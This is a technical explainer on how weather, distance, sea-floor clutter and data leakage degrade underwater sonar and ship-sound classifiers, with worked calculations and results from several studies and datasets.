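Breaking waves trap air in bubbles, which make noise as they form. Hildebrand, Frasier and colleagues (2021) modelled this noise in *An empirical model for wind-generated ocean noise*, using a total of 138 years of recordings from 72 sites. Wind is often the main source of noise between 400 Hz and 20 kHz. Below 400 Hz, distant shipping usually masks the wind noise, and the noise level rarely follows the local wind. The model may be less reliable close to mountainous coasts because the team excluded recordings in which noise and wind speed did not correlate, which was common at sites near high islands.

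DEMON uses the 800–3800 Hz band to find the propeller's beat, and this band lies entirely within the frequency range of wind noise. Many machinery tones lie below that range, so a gale can mask the propeller's beat while leaving those tones detectable.

A common approximation for wind noise, which the interactive *Wenz Curves Ambient Noise Generator* uses, is

NL = 50 + 7.5√U + 20 log f − 40 log(f + 0.4)

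where NL is the noise level in decibels per hertz of bandwidth, U the wind speed in metres per second and f the frequency in kilohertz. At 1 kHz it gives 55 dB in a near-calm wind of 2 m/s and 70 dB in a strong breeze of 12 m/s, which raises waves of about three metres in the open sea. The formula also agrees fairly well with measurements. For a 7 m/s wind at 5 kHz it gives 54.5 dB, and Yang, Nystuen and colleagues (2023), in *Open ocean ambient noise data*, found a typical level of about 53 dB at six moorings in the Pacific.

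Wind noise matters less where there is already a lot of other noise. A course reader from TU Delft gives the rule for combining sources, which is to convert each level to a power, add the powers and convert back:

total = 10 log(10^(L₁/10) + 10^(L₂/10))

Suppose ships near a busy port produce 65 dB of noise at 1 kHz. If a storm raises the wind noise from 55 to 70 dB, the total rises from 65.4 to 71.2 dB. That is an increase of about 6 dB, compared with 15 dB for the wind noise alone, so the storm is a smaller shift for a classifier near the port than for one in a quiet sea.

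Rain falls on the ocean 10–20% of the time, according to Yang and colleagues, and can be louder than breaking waves. In their data, drizzle produced a peak near 15 kHz, far above the bands that most ship classifiers use. According to an overview in Acoustics Today (2007), this peak comes from the resonance of bubbles that the drops create, and heavier rain tends to obscure it and flatten the spectrum. Heavy rain is a greater problem for ship classifiers than drizzle because its noise extends to lower frequencies.

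### How noise shortens range

Under spherical spreading, sound from a ship spreads equally in all directions, and the transmission loss at a distance of r metres is 20 log r dB. In the earlier sonar-equation example, a loss of 70 dB left an SNR of 15 dB. If a classifier needs that 15 dB, its maximum range is 3,160 metres, where the loss reaches 70 dB. If the noise rises by 10 dB, the maximum loss falls to 60 dB and the range to 1,000 metres. Any 10 dB rise in noise divides the range by 10^(10/20), or about 3.2, and the area covered by ten.

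The next table applies this to a ship that a classifier can barely identify at 10 kilometres in a light wind. It assumes that wind produces all the noise and that the classifier relies on frequencies near 1 kHz.

| Wind speed | Beaufort number | Noise at 1 kHz | Range for the same SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 2 | 55 dB | 10 km |
| 5 m/s | 3 | 61 dB | 4.9 km |
| 12 m/s | 6 | 70 dB | 1.7 km |
| 16 m/s | 7 | 74 dB | 1.1 km |

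These figures vary in practice. Yang and colleagues found that noise at a given wind speed had a standard deviation of 2–3 dB, and a 3 dB change in noise changes the range by a factor of 1.4. Spreading loss also grows more slowly with distance where the surface and seabed, or a duct, confine the sound. If it grows as 10 log r, a 10 dB rise in noise divides the range by ten.

Low SNR is common at sea. Najamuddin, Sheikh and Sha'ameri (2026), in *Feature-Enriched Deep Learning*, cite research in which 90% of ships had an SNR below 0 dB. Such ships may still be classifiable, because a tone concentrates its power in a narrow band. For example, suppose a ship is as loud as flat noise across a 1,000 Hz band, with 1% of the ship's power in one steady tone. A spectrogram with 1 Hz resolution puts only a thousandth of the noise in the same cell as the tone, so the tone stands 10 dB above the noise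 there. The ship's broadband sound is not concentrated in this way, so a classifier that depends on the overall shape of the spectrum will fail sooner as the wind rises than one that uses tones.

### Bubbles and a rough surface

Bubbles also absorb and scatter sound, most strongly near the frequency at which they resonate. Just below the surface, a bubble with a radius of 1 mm resonates at about 3.3 kHz, and one with a radius of 0.1 mm at about 33 kHz. Large bubbles rise quickly, while waves can carry small ones several metres down, so a bubble cloud affects high frequencies most.

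Yang and colleagues sorted about 1.35 million noise samples by wind speed and found that noise below 4 kHz kept rising with the wind. Above 4 kHz, it began to drop once the wind passed about 15 m/s, and in winds of 21–23 m/s the level above 20 kHz was close to that of a fairly calm sea. They think the thick bubble layer in strong winds absorbs the noise of breaking waves on its way down. A ship's propeller is in or just below the same layer, so the layer probably weakens the propeller's high frequencies too, and a quieter background may not improve the SNR.

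The standard noise models that Yang and colleagues checked predict that noise rises with wind at every frequency, so a developer who uses one to simulate a gale will add too much noise above about 4 kHz. This error matters little for the ship classifiers described so far, which use lower frequencies, but it matters for classifiers of higher-pitched sounds such as dolphin whistles.

Waves also weaken the mirror-like reflection that a flat surface gives. On a rough surface, different patches reflect the sound at slightly different times, so the copies no longer line up. Theory gives the fraction of the mirror-like reflection's amplitude that remains:

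R = exp(−2k²σ² sin²θ)

Here k is 2π times the frequency divided by the speed of sound, σ is the standard deviation of the surface height (about a quarter of the significant wave height), and θ is the angle between the ray and the surface. The rest of the sound arrives spread over a range of times and directions instead of as a distinct second copy.

In the earlier geometry, the noise source is 5 metres down and the hydrophone is 100 metres down and 130 metres away. The reflection arrives inverted about 4 milliseconds after the direct sound, which creates notches in the spectrum near 250 Hz and its multiples.

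| Significant wave height | R at 250 Hz | Notch near 250 Hz | R at 1 kHz | Notch near 1 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.99 | 26 dB | 0.81 | 13 dB |
| 3 m | 0.61 | 8 dB | 0.0004 | none |

Bigger waves erase the upper part of the interference pattern and weaken the lower part. If the pattern helps reveal a ship's size, as Domingos and colleagues suggested, a network trained in calm water loses part of that cue in rough water, even when the ship is close and loud.

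Roughness matters less for a single reflection at long range. At two kilometres, the same ray meets the surface at only 3°, and R at 1 kHz with three-metre waves is 0.95. But sound in a surface duct reflects many times, and after 20 such reflections the mirror-like part would have about a third of its original amplitude.

### What distance does

As a ship moves from 1 to 25 kilometres away, spherical spreading lowers its received level by 28 dB at every frequency. Absorption adds a further loss of about 0.1 dB at 100 Hz, 2 dB at 1 kHz, 7 dB at 4 kHz and 28 dB at 10 kHz, by Thorp's formula, a standard approximation. For a classifier that uses frequencies up to a few kilohertz, the drop in overall level is much larger than the change in balance between low and high frequencies. Above 10 kHz, absorption loss is at least as large as spreading loss.

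In *Transfer Learning for Distance Classification of Marine Vessels Using Underwater Sound*, Decrop, Deneudt and colleagues (2025) trained a network to sort vessels by distance using only their sound. This is useful for monitoring a protected area, but it also points to a risk for ship-type classifiers. If the tankers in an archive kept to a distant shipping lane while the tugs worked near the hydrophone, a network could score well by learning to label faint, dull sounds as tankers, and it would then mislabel a distant tug as a tanker.

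### Experiments on sea state and range

Najamuddin and colleagues studied weather and distance together in a separate simulation, also from 2026. They generated ship noise at several speeds, added noise for different sea states (a scale of wave height from 0 to 9) and traced the sound through water with various sound speed profiles. They trained three convolutional networks, one each on sea states 1 (ripples of up to 10 centimetres), 4 (waves of 1.25–2.5 metres) and 7 (waves of 6–9 metres), and tested all three under every condition.

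The network trained on sea state 7 generalised best to the other sea states, with a gain of about 20% in an analysis of ROC curves. Performance dropped by about 30% when the ship was 25 kilometres away, and results in convergence and shadow zones depended heavily on knowing the exact range. Noise cannot account for all of the 30% drop, because distance also changed the sound's paths in this simulation. The 20% gain does not show that the network could handle a real storm. Najamuddin and colleagues describe sea state as a source of noise, and a network can learn to tolerate noise without ever receiving sound altered by bubbles or a rough surface.

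Binder and Hines (2019), in *Range-dependent impacts of ocean acoustic propagation on automated classification*, tested the effect of distance by playing modified bowhead and humpback calls through 1 to 10 kilometres of water in the Gulf of Mexico and classifying the recordings. A classifier trained on calls recorded near the source did worse as distance grew, and falling SNR appeared to explain most of the loss. They recommend training on calls from a variety of distances, or on relatively low-SNR calls if only a small training set is available.

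Hines and Binder's earlier report on the trial contains the results behind this advice. They trained the classifier at each distance and tested it at all the others. Training on distant calls and testing on near ones generally worked better than the reverse. For example, training at 10 kilometres and testing at 1 kilometre gave an AUC of 0.95. Murphy and Hines had found a similar pattern when they varied SNR.

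The distances do not apply directly to living whales. The loudspeaker could not reproduce the lowest notes, so the team shifted all the calls up to 1–4 kHz, which also shortened them. Sound at those frequencies fades faster than the original calls, which go down to about 50 Hz, and the background noise includes more wind noise relative to shipping noise.

### When does training on noisy recordings help?

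Work on a whale classifier at sea and a ship classifier in simulation led to much the same advice. This would be expected, because a cue strong enough to detect in a noisy recording is usually present in a quiet one too, but a faint cue in a quiet recording may disappear in noise.

An invented example puts numbers on this. A classifier separates two types of ship using two measurements, one from a low machinery tone and one from the propeller band. On both, the average is +1 for the first type and −1 for the second. The machinery measurement has a standard deviation of 1 in all weather. The propeller measurement has a standard deviation of 0.5 in calm water and 3 in rough water. The best linear classifier weights each measurement by one divided by its variance. Training in calm water therefore gives the propeller four times the weight of the machinery, while training in rough water gives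 it one ninth. The resulting accuracies are:

| Training data | Tested in calm water | Tested in rough water |
|---|---|---|
| Calm water | 98.7% | 66.1% |
| Rough water | 86.6% | 85.4% |

A classifier trained in rough water is steadier, but it loses 12 percentage points of accuracy in calm water because it has learned not to use the propeller band, the best cue there. A crew that mostly works in calm seas could be worse off with it. A more flexible model trained on both kinds of water could estimate the noise from the clip and use the propeller band only when the band is clear. This is a good reason to prefer varied training data, as Binder and Hines do, and to treat low-SNR data alone as second best.

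Training data can also be too noisy. In Hines and Binder's trial, the inaudible calls from 20 kilometres were of little use for either training or testing, because a classifier can learn only about the noise from such recordings. If most of the humpback recordings came from a windy day, it might even learn to associate wind with humpbacks.

Adding noise to recordings cannot reproduce the effect of a changed channel either. In the earlier tug example, a second path changed the difference between the two tones from +6 to −6 dB. A developer might instead add equal noise at both frequencies to the original recording. If the tones have powers of 4 and 1 and the noise has a power of 4, the totals are 8 and 5, and the difference shrinks from 6 dB to 2 dB. More noise brings the difference closer to zero but never makes it negative, so the training data will not contain a tug that sounds like the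 one in the new channel.

How much this matters depends on the place. Binder's doctoral thesis, *Impacts of Environment-Dependent Acoustic Propagation on Passive Acoustic Monitoring of Cetaceans*, combined the sea trial with simulations of other environments. Falling SNR explained most of the lost performance in many of them, but distortion by the channel caused up to 40% of the loss in some, mainly where the sound speed profile sent much of the sound into the surface or seabed. Hines and Binder's error-free result came from a single simulated environment, so it may not hold in others. Binder also expects that, where noise is the main problem, an array of hydrophones would help more than adjusting the classifier's settings.

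A developer can separate the effect of storm noise from a storm's other effects by adding recorded storm noise to calm-water clips until their SNR matches that of real storm clips. Suppose accuracy is 90% on the calm clips, 75% after adding the noise and 65% on the real storm clips. Noise then accounts for 15 of the 25 points lost. Changes in the channel are a likely cause of the other 10, but changes in the ships' own sound may also contribute, because ships often slow down in heavy seas.

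## Why do active and imaging sonar classifiers fail in a new place?

An active sonar's pulse travels through the water to a target and back, and it also echoes off the seabed, the surface and anything else in its way. These unwanted echoes, called clutter, differ from site to site, so a classifier at a new site has to handle new clutter as well as known targets in different water.

### A pulse that travels out and back

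For an echo heard against noise, the sonar equation becomes

SNR = source level − 2 × transmission loss + target strength − (noise level − array gain)

Target strength measures how strongly an object reflects sound. In active sonar, sound travels to the object and back, so each extra decibel of one-way transmission loss weakens the echo by two decibels. Noise shortens the range less than it does for passive sonar. Under spherical spreading, 10 dB more noise divides an active sonar's range by 1.8 and a passive sonar's by 3.2.

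Multipath also distorts an active sonar's signal twice, once on the way to the target and once on the way back. In the channel from the tug example, where a second copy arrives 4 milliseconds late at 0.6 of the amplitude, the echo has three parts, at 0, 4 and 8 milliseconds, with amplitudes of 1, 1.2 and 0.36. The middle part is the strongest because it combines two routes with the same delay, one direct on the way out and reflected on the way back, the other reflected on the way out and direct on the way back. The notches in the spectrum deepen from 8 dB to 16 dB.

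### Reverberation and clutter

Reverberation is the sum of many small echoes, mostly from the rough seabed and sea surface. A louder pulse does not help, because it strengthens the reverberation as much as the target's echo. The matched filter cannot remove reverberation either, because these echoes are also copies of the pulse.

A common model, Lambert's rule, gives the strength of the sound that a square metre of seabed sends back as

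scattering strength = μ + 20 log(sin θ)

where θ is the angle between the ray and the seabed, and μ depends on the seabed. With μ at −27 dB, the result is −48 dB at 5° and −42 dB at 10°. A new sound speed profile that steepens the rays from 5° to 10° therefore raises the reverberation from the same seabed by 6 dB.

Some features stand out from this background and resemble targets. Arrabito, Allen and colleagues describe strong echoes from geological features on or beneath the seafloor, such as buried channels, in a number of coastal regions. A classifier trained only on data from a coast without buried channels has no examples to learn from that they are not targets.

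### Steel and granite spheres in simulated seas

The TNO study by Kuijf and colleagues measured how much performance a classifier loses in a new environment and how much of that loss local data recovers. The team simulated three shallow-water sound speed profiles (uniform, winter, and summer with a weak surface duct) at depths of 50 to 250 metres, and one deep-water profile at 500 to 2,500 metres. They combined each profile and depth with four sediments, from coarse clay to very coarse sand, to produce 80 environments.

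Each environment had 12 pings, six with 100 steel spheres each as targets and six with 100 granite spheres each as clutter. The spheres lay 2 to 15 kilometres from a sonar 25 metres deep, with wind noise for sea state 3 and no shipping.

Three models classified the echoes. The support vector machine (SVM) draws a single linear boundary. The fully connected network (FCN) passes all the input values through two small layers, and the convolutional network (CNN) looks for local patterns. The team trained each in three ways:

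- With no local data, the model learned from every environment except those with one particular profile, sediment or depth, and the team tested it on the ones left out.
- With fine-tuning, the same model then trained on 60% of the data from one left-out environment, and the team tested it on the other 40%.
- With local data only, a new model trained on that 60% alone.

The next table gives the AUC for each left-out profile and sediment.

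| Left out | SVM, no local data | FCN, no local data | CNN, no local data | CNN, fine-tuned | CNN, local data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform profile | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Winter profile | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Summer profile | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Deep-water profile | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Coarse clay | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
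| Medium silt | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Medium sand | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Very coarse sand | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Fine-tuning raised the CNN's AUC by 0.08 to 0.16. Without local data, the SVM did little better than guessing, but it scored 0.67 to 0.83 on the four profiles when trained on local data alone. A straight boundary can therefore separate steel from granite fairly well within one environment, but a boundary learned in one environment does not work in the others.

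The results for depth, here for the CNN, are less regular.

| Depth left out | No local data | Fine-tuned | Local data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 100 m | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 150 m | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 200 m | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 250 m | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 500 m | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 m | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 1,500 m | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 2,000 m | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
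| 2,500 m | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Local data did not always help. At 1,500 metres, fine-tuning lowered the CNN's AUC from 0.94 to 0.90. At 50 metres, the FCN reached 0.88 when it trained on local data alone but only 0.73 when it started from the general model.

Kuijf and colleagues attribute the harder cases to multipath, where reflected copies of an echo arrive as well as the direct one. Clay absorbs much of the sound that hits it, so the sonar receives little besides the direct echo. Sand reflects more sound, and the extra copies overlap with the direct echo. In deep water, the copies arrive far apart. In water 50 metres deep, the team suggests, the reflected sound hits the surface and seabed so often that it fades. At 100 and 150 metres, the copies are still strong and arrive close together.

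The geometry supports this account. For a target 5 kilometres away at half the water depth, assuming straight rays, the route via the seabed is 1.5 metres longer than the direct route in 100 metres of water. An echo that takes the seabed route one way and the direct route the other therefore appears less than a metre behind the first echo. In 2,000 metres of water, the seabed route is about 720 metres longer, and the later echo appears about 360 metres behind. The classifier's snippet covers only 154 metres of range, so it does not include that echo.

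These AUCs are not reliable forecasts of how a real sonar would perform. A sphere reflects sound equally in every direction, whereas the echo of a submarine or a wreck depends on which way it faces. The team acknowledges that its targets and environments lack the imperfections of measured data and that its models are simple, but thinks local data would still help.

A model could also have learned to tell objects near the seabed from objects higher up, instead of granite from steel. The granite spheres were always one metre above the seabed, while the steel ones were at random depths, and depth affects multipath. This could help explain the high scores in deep water, where most of the steel spheres were far above the seabed. A classifier that used this cue would probably miss a target resting on the bottom.

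Sixty per cent of one environment is also a lot of local data: up to 720 labelled echoes, half of them from targets. A crew arriving in a new area will rarely have hundreds of labelled target echoes. Kuijf and colleagues propose adding simulated target echoes to locally recorded background.

### Two trials on the Malta Plateau

Murphy and Hines (2010), in *Aural classification and temporal robustness*, tested a classifier on echoes that the NATO research ship *Alliance* recorded between Malta and Sicily in May 2007 and May 2009. The ship followed the same track both times and sent a pulse every two minutes. The targets were an oil rig and a wellhead, and the clutter came from geological features. In 2007 the sea was rough and the sound speed profile bent sound downwards, whereas in 2009 the sea was nearly calm and the sound speed was almost uniform.

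Like Hines and Binder's whale classifier, Murphy and Hines's classifier uses features modelled on human hearing, such as an echo's peak loudness. Murphy and Hines selected similar numbers of target and clutter echoes, with similar SNRs, so that the classifier could not just label strong echoes as targets. They trained it on the 2007 echoes.

| Test data | AUC | Targets labelled correctly | Clutter labelled correctly |
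|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 (the training data) | 0.910 | 89% | 77% |
| 2009 | 0.856 | 90% | 64% |

At the threshold set in 2007, the classifier found as many targets as before, but its false-alarm rate rose from 23% to 36%. A crew that checked only whether known targets still raised alarms would have missed this increase.

Murphy and Hines then tried every combination of settings and reported a best AUC of 0.903 on the 2009 data. They took this as evidence that the classifier is robust over time, but they had used the test data to choose the settings, so 0.856 is the fairer estimate.

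Even that figure covers only new water at the same site, with the same rig, wellhead and geology in both years. The number of echoes also overstates the variety of the data. The team turned 233 target echoes from 2007 into 19,152 by adding weaker copies that had leaked into neighbouring beams.

A later Canadian trial shows how a classifier can rely on a cue specific to one recording. In *Classifying Continuous Active Sonar Echoes for Target Recognition* (2014), Murphy, Hines and Dunphy compared half-second pulses with 18-second ones in 20 metres of water off Florida, using the hull of a research ship as the target. They tested the classifier on its own training data, where it reached an AUC of 0.88 with the short pulses and 0.94 with the long ones. The ship was moving away at a steady 5 knots, and its motion gave the long-pulse echoes an audible chirp. The team suspects that the classifier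 used this chirp, which a stationary target would not produce.

In the same shallow-water trial, the detector picked up 237 echoes from the ship and about 175,000 clutter contacts. With the long pulses, the classifier labelled 13% of its clutter sample as targets. At that rate, it would raise nearly 23,000 false alarms on the full 175,000 contacts.

Another approach is to train on the local clutter. Stinco, Tesei and LePage (2023), in *Unsupervised active sonar contact classification through anomaly detection*, look for contacts that differ from what is normal in the area. This requires no examples of targets, but it can also flag an unusual rock or wreck.

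### Pictures of the seabed

Mine hunters need more detail than these long-range sonars provide, so many use synthetic aperture sonar (SAS). An underwater vehicle sends pulses as it moves along a straight track, and software combines the echoes as if one very long array had received them. The result looks like a black-and-white photograph in which a mine usually appears as a bright patch with a dark shadow behind it.

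Gerg and Williams (2018) used images from the MUSCLE system in *Additional Representations for Improving Synthetic Aperture Sonar Classification*. MUSCLE works at around 300 kHz, a wavelength of 5 millimetres, and has a range of 140 metres. At that distance, an ordinary array one metre long would blur together objects less than 70 centimetres apart. Synthetic aperture sonar (SAS) can separate objects a few centimetres apart, and its resolution does not change with distance. Gerg and Monga (2020), in *Structural Prior Driven Regularized Deep Learning for Sonar Image Classification*, see this as a reason deep learning works well on such images.

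Over such short distances, ocean layering matters less than it does for long-range sonar, and the seabed matters more. Sand ripples cast their own shadows, rocks can be the size of mines, and mud can partly bury a target. The U.S. Navy's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a 2023 call for proposals, states that the Navy's existing software was built for uniform seabeds with little marine life, and that elsewhere it cannot tell targets from the clutter that animals cause. Unlike rocks, schools of fish move between surveys, so a map of past contacts offers little help. The Navy wanted software that learns in the field from operators' decisions, which is also the idea behind the US Project AMMO.

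Training data can favour easy seabeds because those are the ones developers have recorded. *Similarity-based data mining for online domain adaptation of a sonar ATR system* (2020) trained on mostly flat or gently rippled simulated seabeds because these resembled the small amount of real data available.

### Images that fool a network but not a person

Gerg and Monga (2022), in *Preliminary Results on Distribution Shift Performance of Deep Networks*, deliberately looked for SAS images that convolutional networks would get wrong. They used three kinds of change:

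- They applied sonar-related transformations that leave the meaning of the image the same.
- They added quadratic phase error, a common SAS fault that defocuses the image. It can arise when the vehicle's track curves slightly and the software assumes that it is straight. At 300 kHz, a deviation of 1.25 millimetres changes the round trip by half a wavelength.
- They inserted real targets into real backgrounds on which the networks had never seen them.

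All three could fool the networks, although human operators could interpret the images easily. Susceptibility varied widely with a network's design and training. Many networks relied almost entirely on low spatial frequencies (broad areas of light and dark) and made little use of fine detail such as edges. A rippled or sloping seabed can change those broad areas while leaving a mine's outline recognisable to a person. Gerg and Monga suggest that such differences may explain why a change of sonar sometimes requires developers to retrain a network completely. They built the images to probe for weaknesses, so the results do not indicate how often a network would fail on an ordinary survey.

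Later work has weakened the case for complete retraining. In *Deep Transfer Learning Across Targets and Sensors with Synthetic Aperture Sonar Data*, Williams (2023) moved a very small network from one synthetic aperture sonar to another. Briefly training the network further on only 50 target examples from the new sonar worked much better than training a new one from scratch, though the two methods did about equally well with 1,200 examples. The two sonars' images had roughly similar resolution, and Williams leaves open whether the method would work between less similar sonars. Because more real examples can be hard to get, Blanford and Williams use simulated images in *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers*.

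To address the gap between people and networks, Gerg and Cotner (2023), in *A Perceptual Metric Prior on Deep Latent Space*, trained a network to arrange images internally to mimic human perception. They report good results on real synthetic aperture sonar (SAS) images unlike those in training. Even so, the survey *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024) found too little research on robustness and called for a shared baseline dataset.

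### Larger networks in an unseen region

The most direct test of classifiers in a new place is *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (Moore, Hurt and Malof, September 2026). The team collected 500,000 SAS image patches from three regions. They trained networks on two regions and tested them on the third, repeating this so that each region served once as the test. They measured average precision (AP), which averages the share of alarms that are true over all detection rates. A perfect classifier scores 100, and guessing would score about 19 because the team balanced the data to 7 targets for every 30 pieces of clutter.

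Two small networks from earlier sonar research scored 55 and 57, and the best large network, ResNeXt-152, scored 89.5. The table shows how five of the networks improved as the team added pretraining on ordinary photographs, then regularisation. Regularisation here means techniques, such as randomly zooming the training images, that keep the network from memorising them.

| Network | Parameters | Sonar data only | With pretraining | With pretraining and regularisation |
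|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24 million | 57.4 | 67.8 | 79.5 |
| ResNeXt-152 | 58 million | 53.2 | 71.4 | 89.5 |
| Swin-Base | 87 million | 52.2 | 75.9 | 84.7 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 88 million | 19.7 | 78.6 | 84.4 |
| ViT-Large | 303 million | 54.0 | 63.0 | 67.1 |

Without pretraining, larger networks had no advantage. ResNeXt-152 was no better than the small networks, and ConvNeXt-Base was no better than guessing. Pretraining on photographs worked better than pretraining on radar or ultrasound images, although those look more like sonar. Photographs may help a network learn to use the fine detail that many of the 2022 networks did not use, but Moore and colleagues did not test this or repeat the 2022 distortions.

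Data augmentation that helps one network may not help another. Moore, Vetaw and Malof (2026), in *A Comparison of Data Augmentation Methods for Training Deep Neural Networks*, found a combination of image changes that raised Swin-Base from 74.8 to 86.3 AP but lowered ResNet-152 from 29.6 to 28.0. They split their images at random, so these scores do not measure performance in a new region.

The 89.5 figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because Moore and colleagues chose the training settings using results on the held-out regions. The balanced data also make false alarms look rarer than they would be on a survey. Suppose a network finds 90% of the targets and 90% of its alarms are correct when there are 7 targets for every 30 pieces of clutter. It then mistakes about 2.3% of the clutter for targets. The team's validation set had 159 pieces of clutter for every target, and at that ratio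 about four in five of the same network's alarms would be false.

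## How much reported accuracy survives a test on unfamiliar ships and hydrophones?

Many published ship classifiers label more than 95% of their test clips correctly. A network can reach such a score by recognising types of ship, or by recognising the particular ships and recordings it trained on. The way the developers split the recordings between training and testing determines which of these the score measures.

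### Where the public recordings come from

| Dataset | Recorded | Place | Ships | Hours | Ship types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShipsEar | 2012–2013 | North-west Spain | 58 | 3 | 11 |
| DeepShip | May 2016 – Oct 2018 | Strait of Georgia, Canada | 265 | 47 | 4 |
| VTUAD (original version) | June – Nov 2017 | Strait of Georgia | about 100 | 49 | 4 |
| Oceanship | July 2020 – Feb 2021 | Strait of Georgia | 892 | 121 | 15 |
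| UniqueShip | May 2016 – Nov 2023 | Strait of Georgia | 4,218 | 3,437 | 11 |

ShipsEar has 90 recordings, many of small harbour craft. Its makers also logged wind speed, water depth, and the hydrophone's depth and gain, according to *Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition* (2024).

The other four datasets come from Ocean Networks Canada (ONC), an observatory whose hydrophones record continuously. Developers label its recordings using the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, type and position by radio. They keep a stretch of sound when only one ship is within a set distance of the hydrophone, usually 2 kilometres.

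These four datasets are not fully independent. *ONCship* (Cao, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) includes a deployment log showing that a single hydrophone, deployed three times, made all the recordings in DeepShip and VTUAD. VTUAD's five months also fall within DeepShip's period, so a developer who trains a classifier on one dataset and tests it on the other may be testing it on ship passages it was trained on.

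### How one ship ends up on both sides of a split

Suppose an archive holds ten tugs and ten cargo ships, each with one five-minute recording cut into 60 clips. A developer shuffles all 1,200 clips and uses 80% for training, so each ship has about 48 clips in training and 12 in the test. One tug has a pump that hums at 61 Hz, a tone no other ship in the archive makes. The network can learn that a 61 Hz hum means "tug" and label all 12 of that tug's test clips correctly, even though other tugs have no such pump. It could also learn to recognise a ship by the sound of rain in its recording. A network that only memorised the 20 ships would score close to 100% on this test and 50% on new ships.

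This is data leakage, and *Improving Underwater Acoustic Classification Through Learnable Gabor Filter Convolution and Attention Mechanisms* measures its effect by splitting DeepShip in three different ways. The results below are for one network.

| Test clips | What they share with the training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | Recordings, including overlapping audio | 99.7% |
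| From other parts of the same recordings | Recordings, but no overlapping audio | 83.9% |
| From other recordings | Some of the ships | 73.3% |

In the random split, each clip lasted 30 seconds and a new one began every 15 seconds, so a clip's two neighbours together contain all of its audio. With four fifths of the clips in training, the chance that both neighbours of a test clip are there is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so the network had already trained on all the audio in nearly two thirds of the test clips.

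Keeping each recording entirely in the training or test set does not remove the leakage, because DeepShip has 613 recordings of only 265 ships, so the same ship can appear in both sets. A ship can be recognisable from one voyage to the next. Cao and colleagues trained a network to distinguish 50 individual ships, using minutes of sound from voyages at least six hours apart. It identified the correct ship more than 53% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing.

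### What happens when every test ship is new

Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *UniqueShip*, built a dataset to prevent this problem and measured how much difference it makes. They propose three rules for dividing ship recordings:

- All the sound from one ship goes into the same part of the split. The team identifies ships by the Maritime Mobile Service Identity, a number that each ship broadcasts over AIS.
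- All the background noise from one day goes into the same part, because neighbouring minutes share weather and distant traffic.
- The dataset's makers publish the split, so that everyone uses the same one.

The team fine-tuned networks pretrained on photographs, then compared splits that follow these rules with random ones. Each figure below is an average over five splits, using Mel spectrograms. Random guessing would score about 25% on DeepShip and 20% on the other datasets, which include a background class.

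| Dataset | Network | Ships in the dataset | Random split | New ships only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShip | Swin | 265 | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| VTUAD, ships within 4 km | Swin | 93 | 88.8% | 41.6% |
| UniqueShip, five classes | Swin | 3,175 | 82.6% | 66.5% |
| UniqueShip, five classes | ViT | 3,175 | 83.7% | 65.0% |
| UniqueShip, five classes | MobileNet | 3,175 | 72.8% | 61.7% |

The 47-point drop on VTUAD is partly due to the dataset's small size. This version contains five tankers and nine passenger ships, so a test set with a tenth of the ships has about one of each. The team also made the random split for VTUAD by shuffling one-second clips, but for DeepShip they shuffled whole recordings. Shuffling whole recordings already removes some of the leakage. UniqueShip's 16-point drop is a better guide to the effect of new ships because it is based on thousands of ships.

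Leakage also affects the choice of network. ViT scored highest on the random split of UniqueShip and Swin scored highest on new ships, though the gap between them was small both times. MobileNet, the smallest of the three, lost the least accuracy on new ships, probably because it had memorised less.

The number of ships in a test matters more than the number of clips. Hashemi and colleagues trained a second model to predict, without the audio, whether Swin had labelled a clip correctly. Always predicting "correct" would be right 61.7% of the time. Given the ship's identity and one other fact, such as its speed, the model was right 76–78% of the time, so some ships are consistently easier to classify than others. Given only the distance to the hydrophone, it did no better than the 61.7% baseline, but every ship was within 2 kilometres, so the effect of longer distances wasn't tested. DeepShip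 has only 17 tugs, so a test set with a tenth of them has about two, and two unusual tugs can distort the result. Accuracy on new DeepShip vessels had a standard deviation of about 8 points across the five splits, compared with 3 for the random splits.

Training on more ships also improves accuracy. Each doubling of the number of ships added 2.4–2.6 points when audio was held at five hours per class, while each doubling of the hours added 0.8–1.3 points when the ships were fixed. Cargo ships make up 2,526 of the 3,175 ships, so the trend may differ for rarer types.

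Recording more ships will not raise these networks' accuracy to 95%. At 2.5 points per doubling of the number of ships, going from 66.5% to 95% would take more than 11 doublings, or over eight million ships, and the world's merchant fleet has roughly 100,000. Part of the remaining error probably isn't caused by unfamiliar ships. Swin most often confused cargo ships with tankers, which can sound nearly identical.

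All of these recordings come from two hydrophones in one strait. The test ships are new, but they pass over the same seabed in the same seasons and are recorded by the same equipment. A training ship and a test ship can also be recorded on the same day, with the same wind and sound speed profile. Hashemi and colleagues suggest separating training and test days as a next step. UniqueShip therefore measures the shift to new ships but gives little evidence about accuracy in new oceans, which may well be lower than 66.5%.

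### What a score above 95% measures

In *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) were suspicious of their own small network's 99.1% score on ShipsEar. They had used a ready-made split of five-second clips that did not identify the source recordings. They point out that another team, which did not divide any ShipsEar recording between training and test data, reached only 64.0% with a standard network and 70.3% with an improved method.

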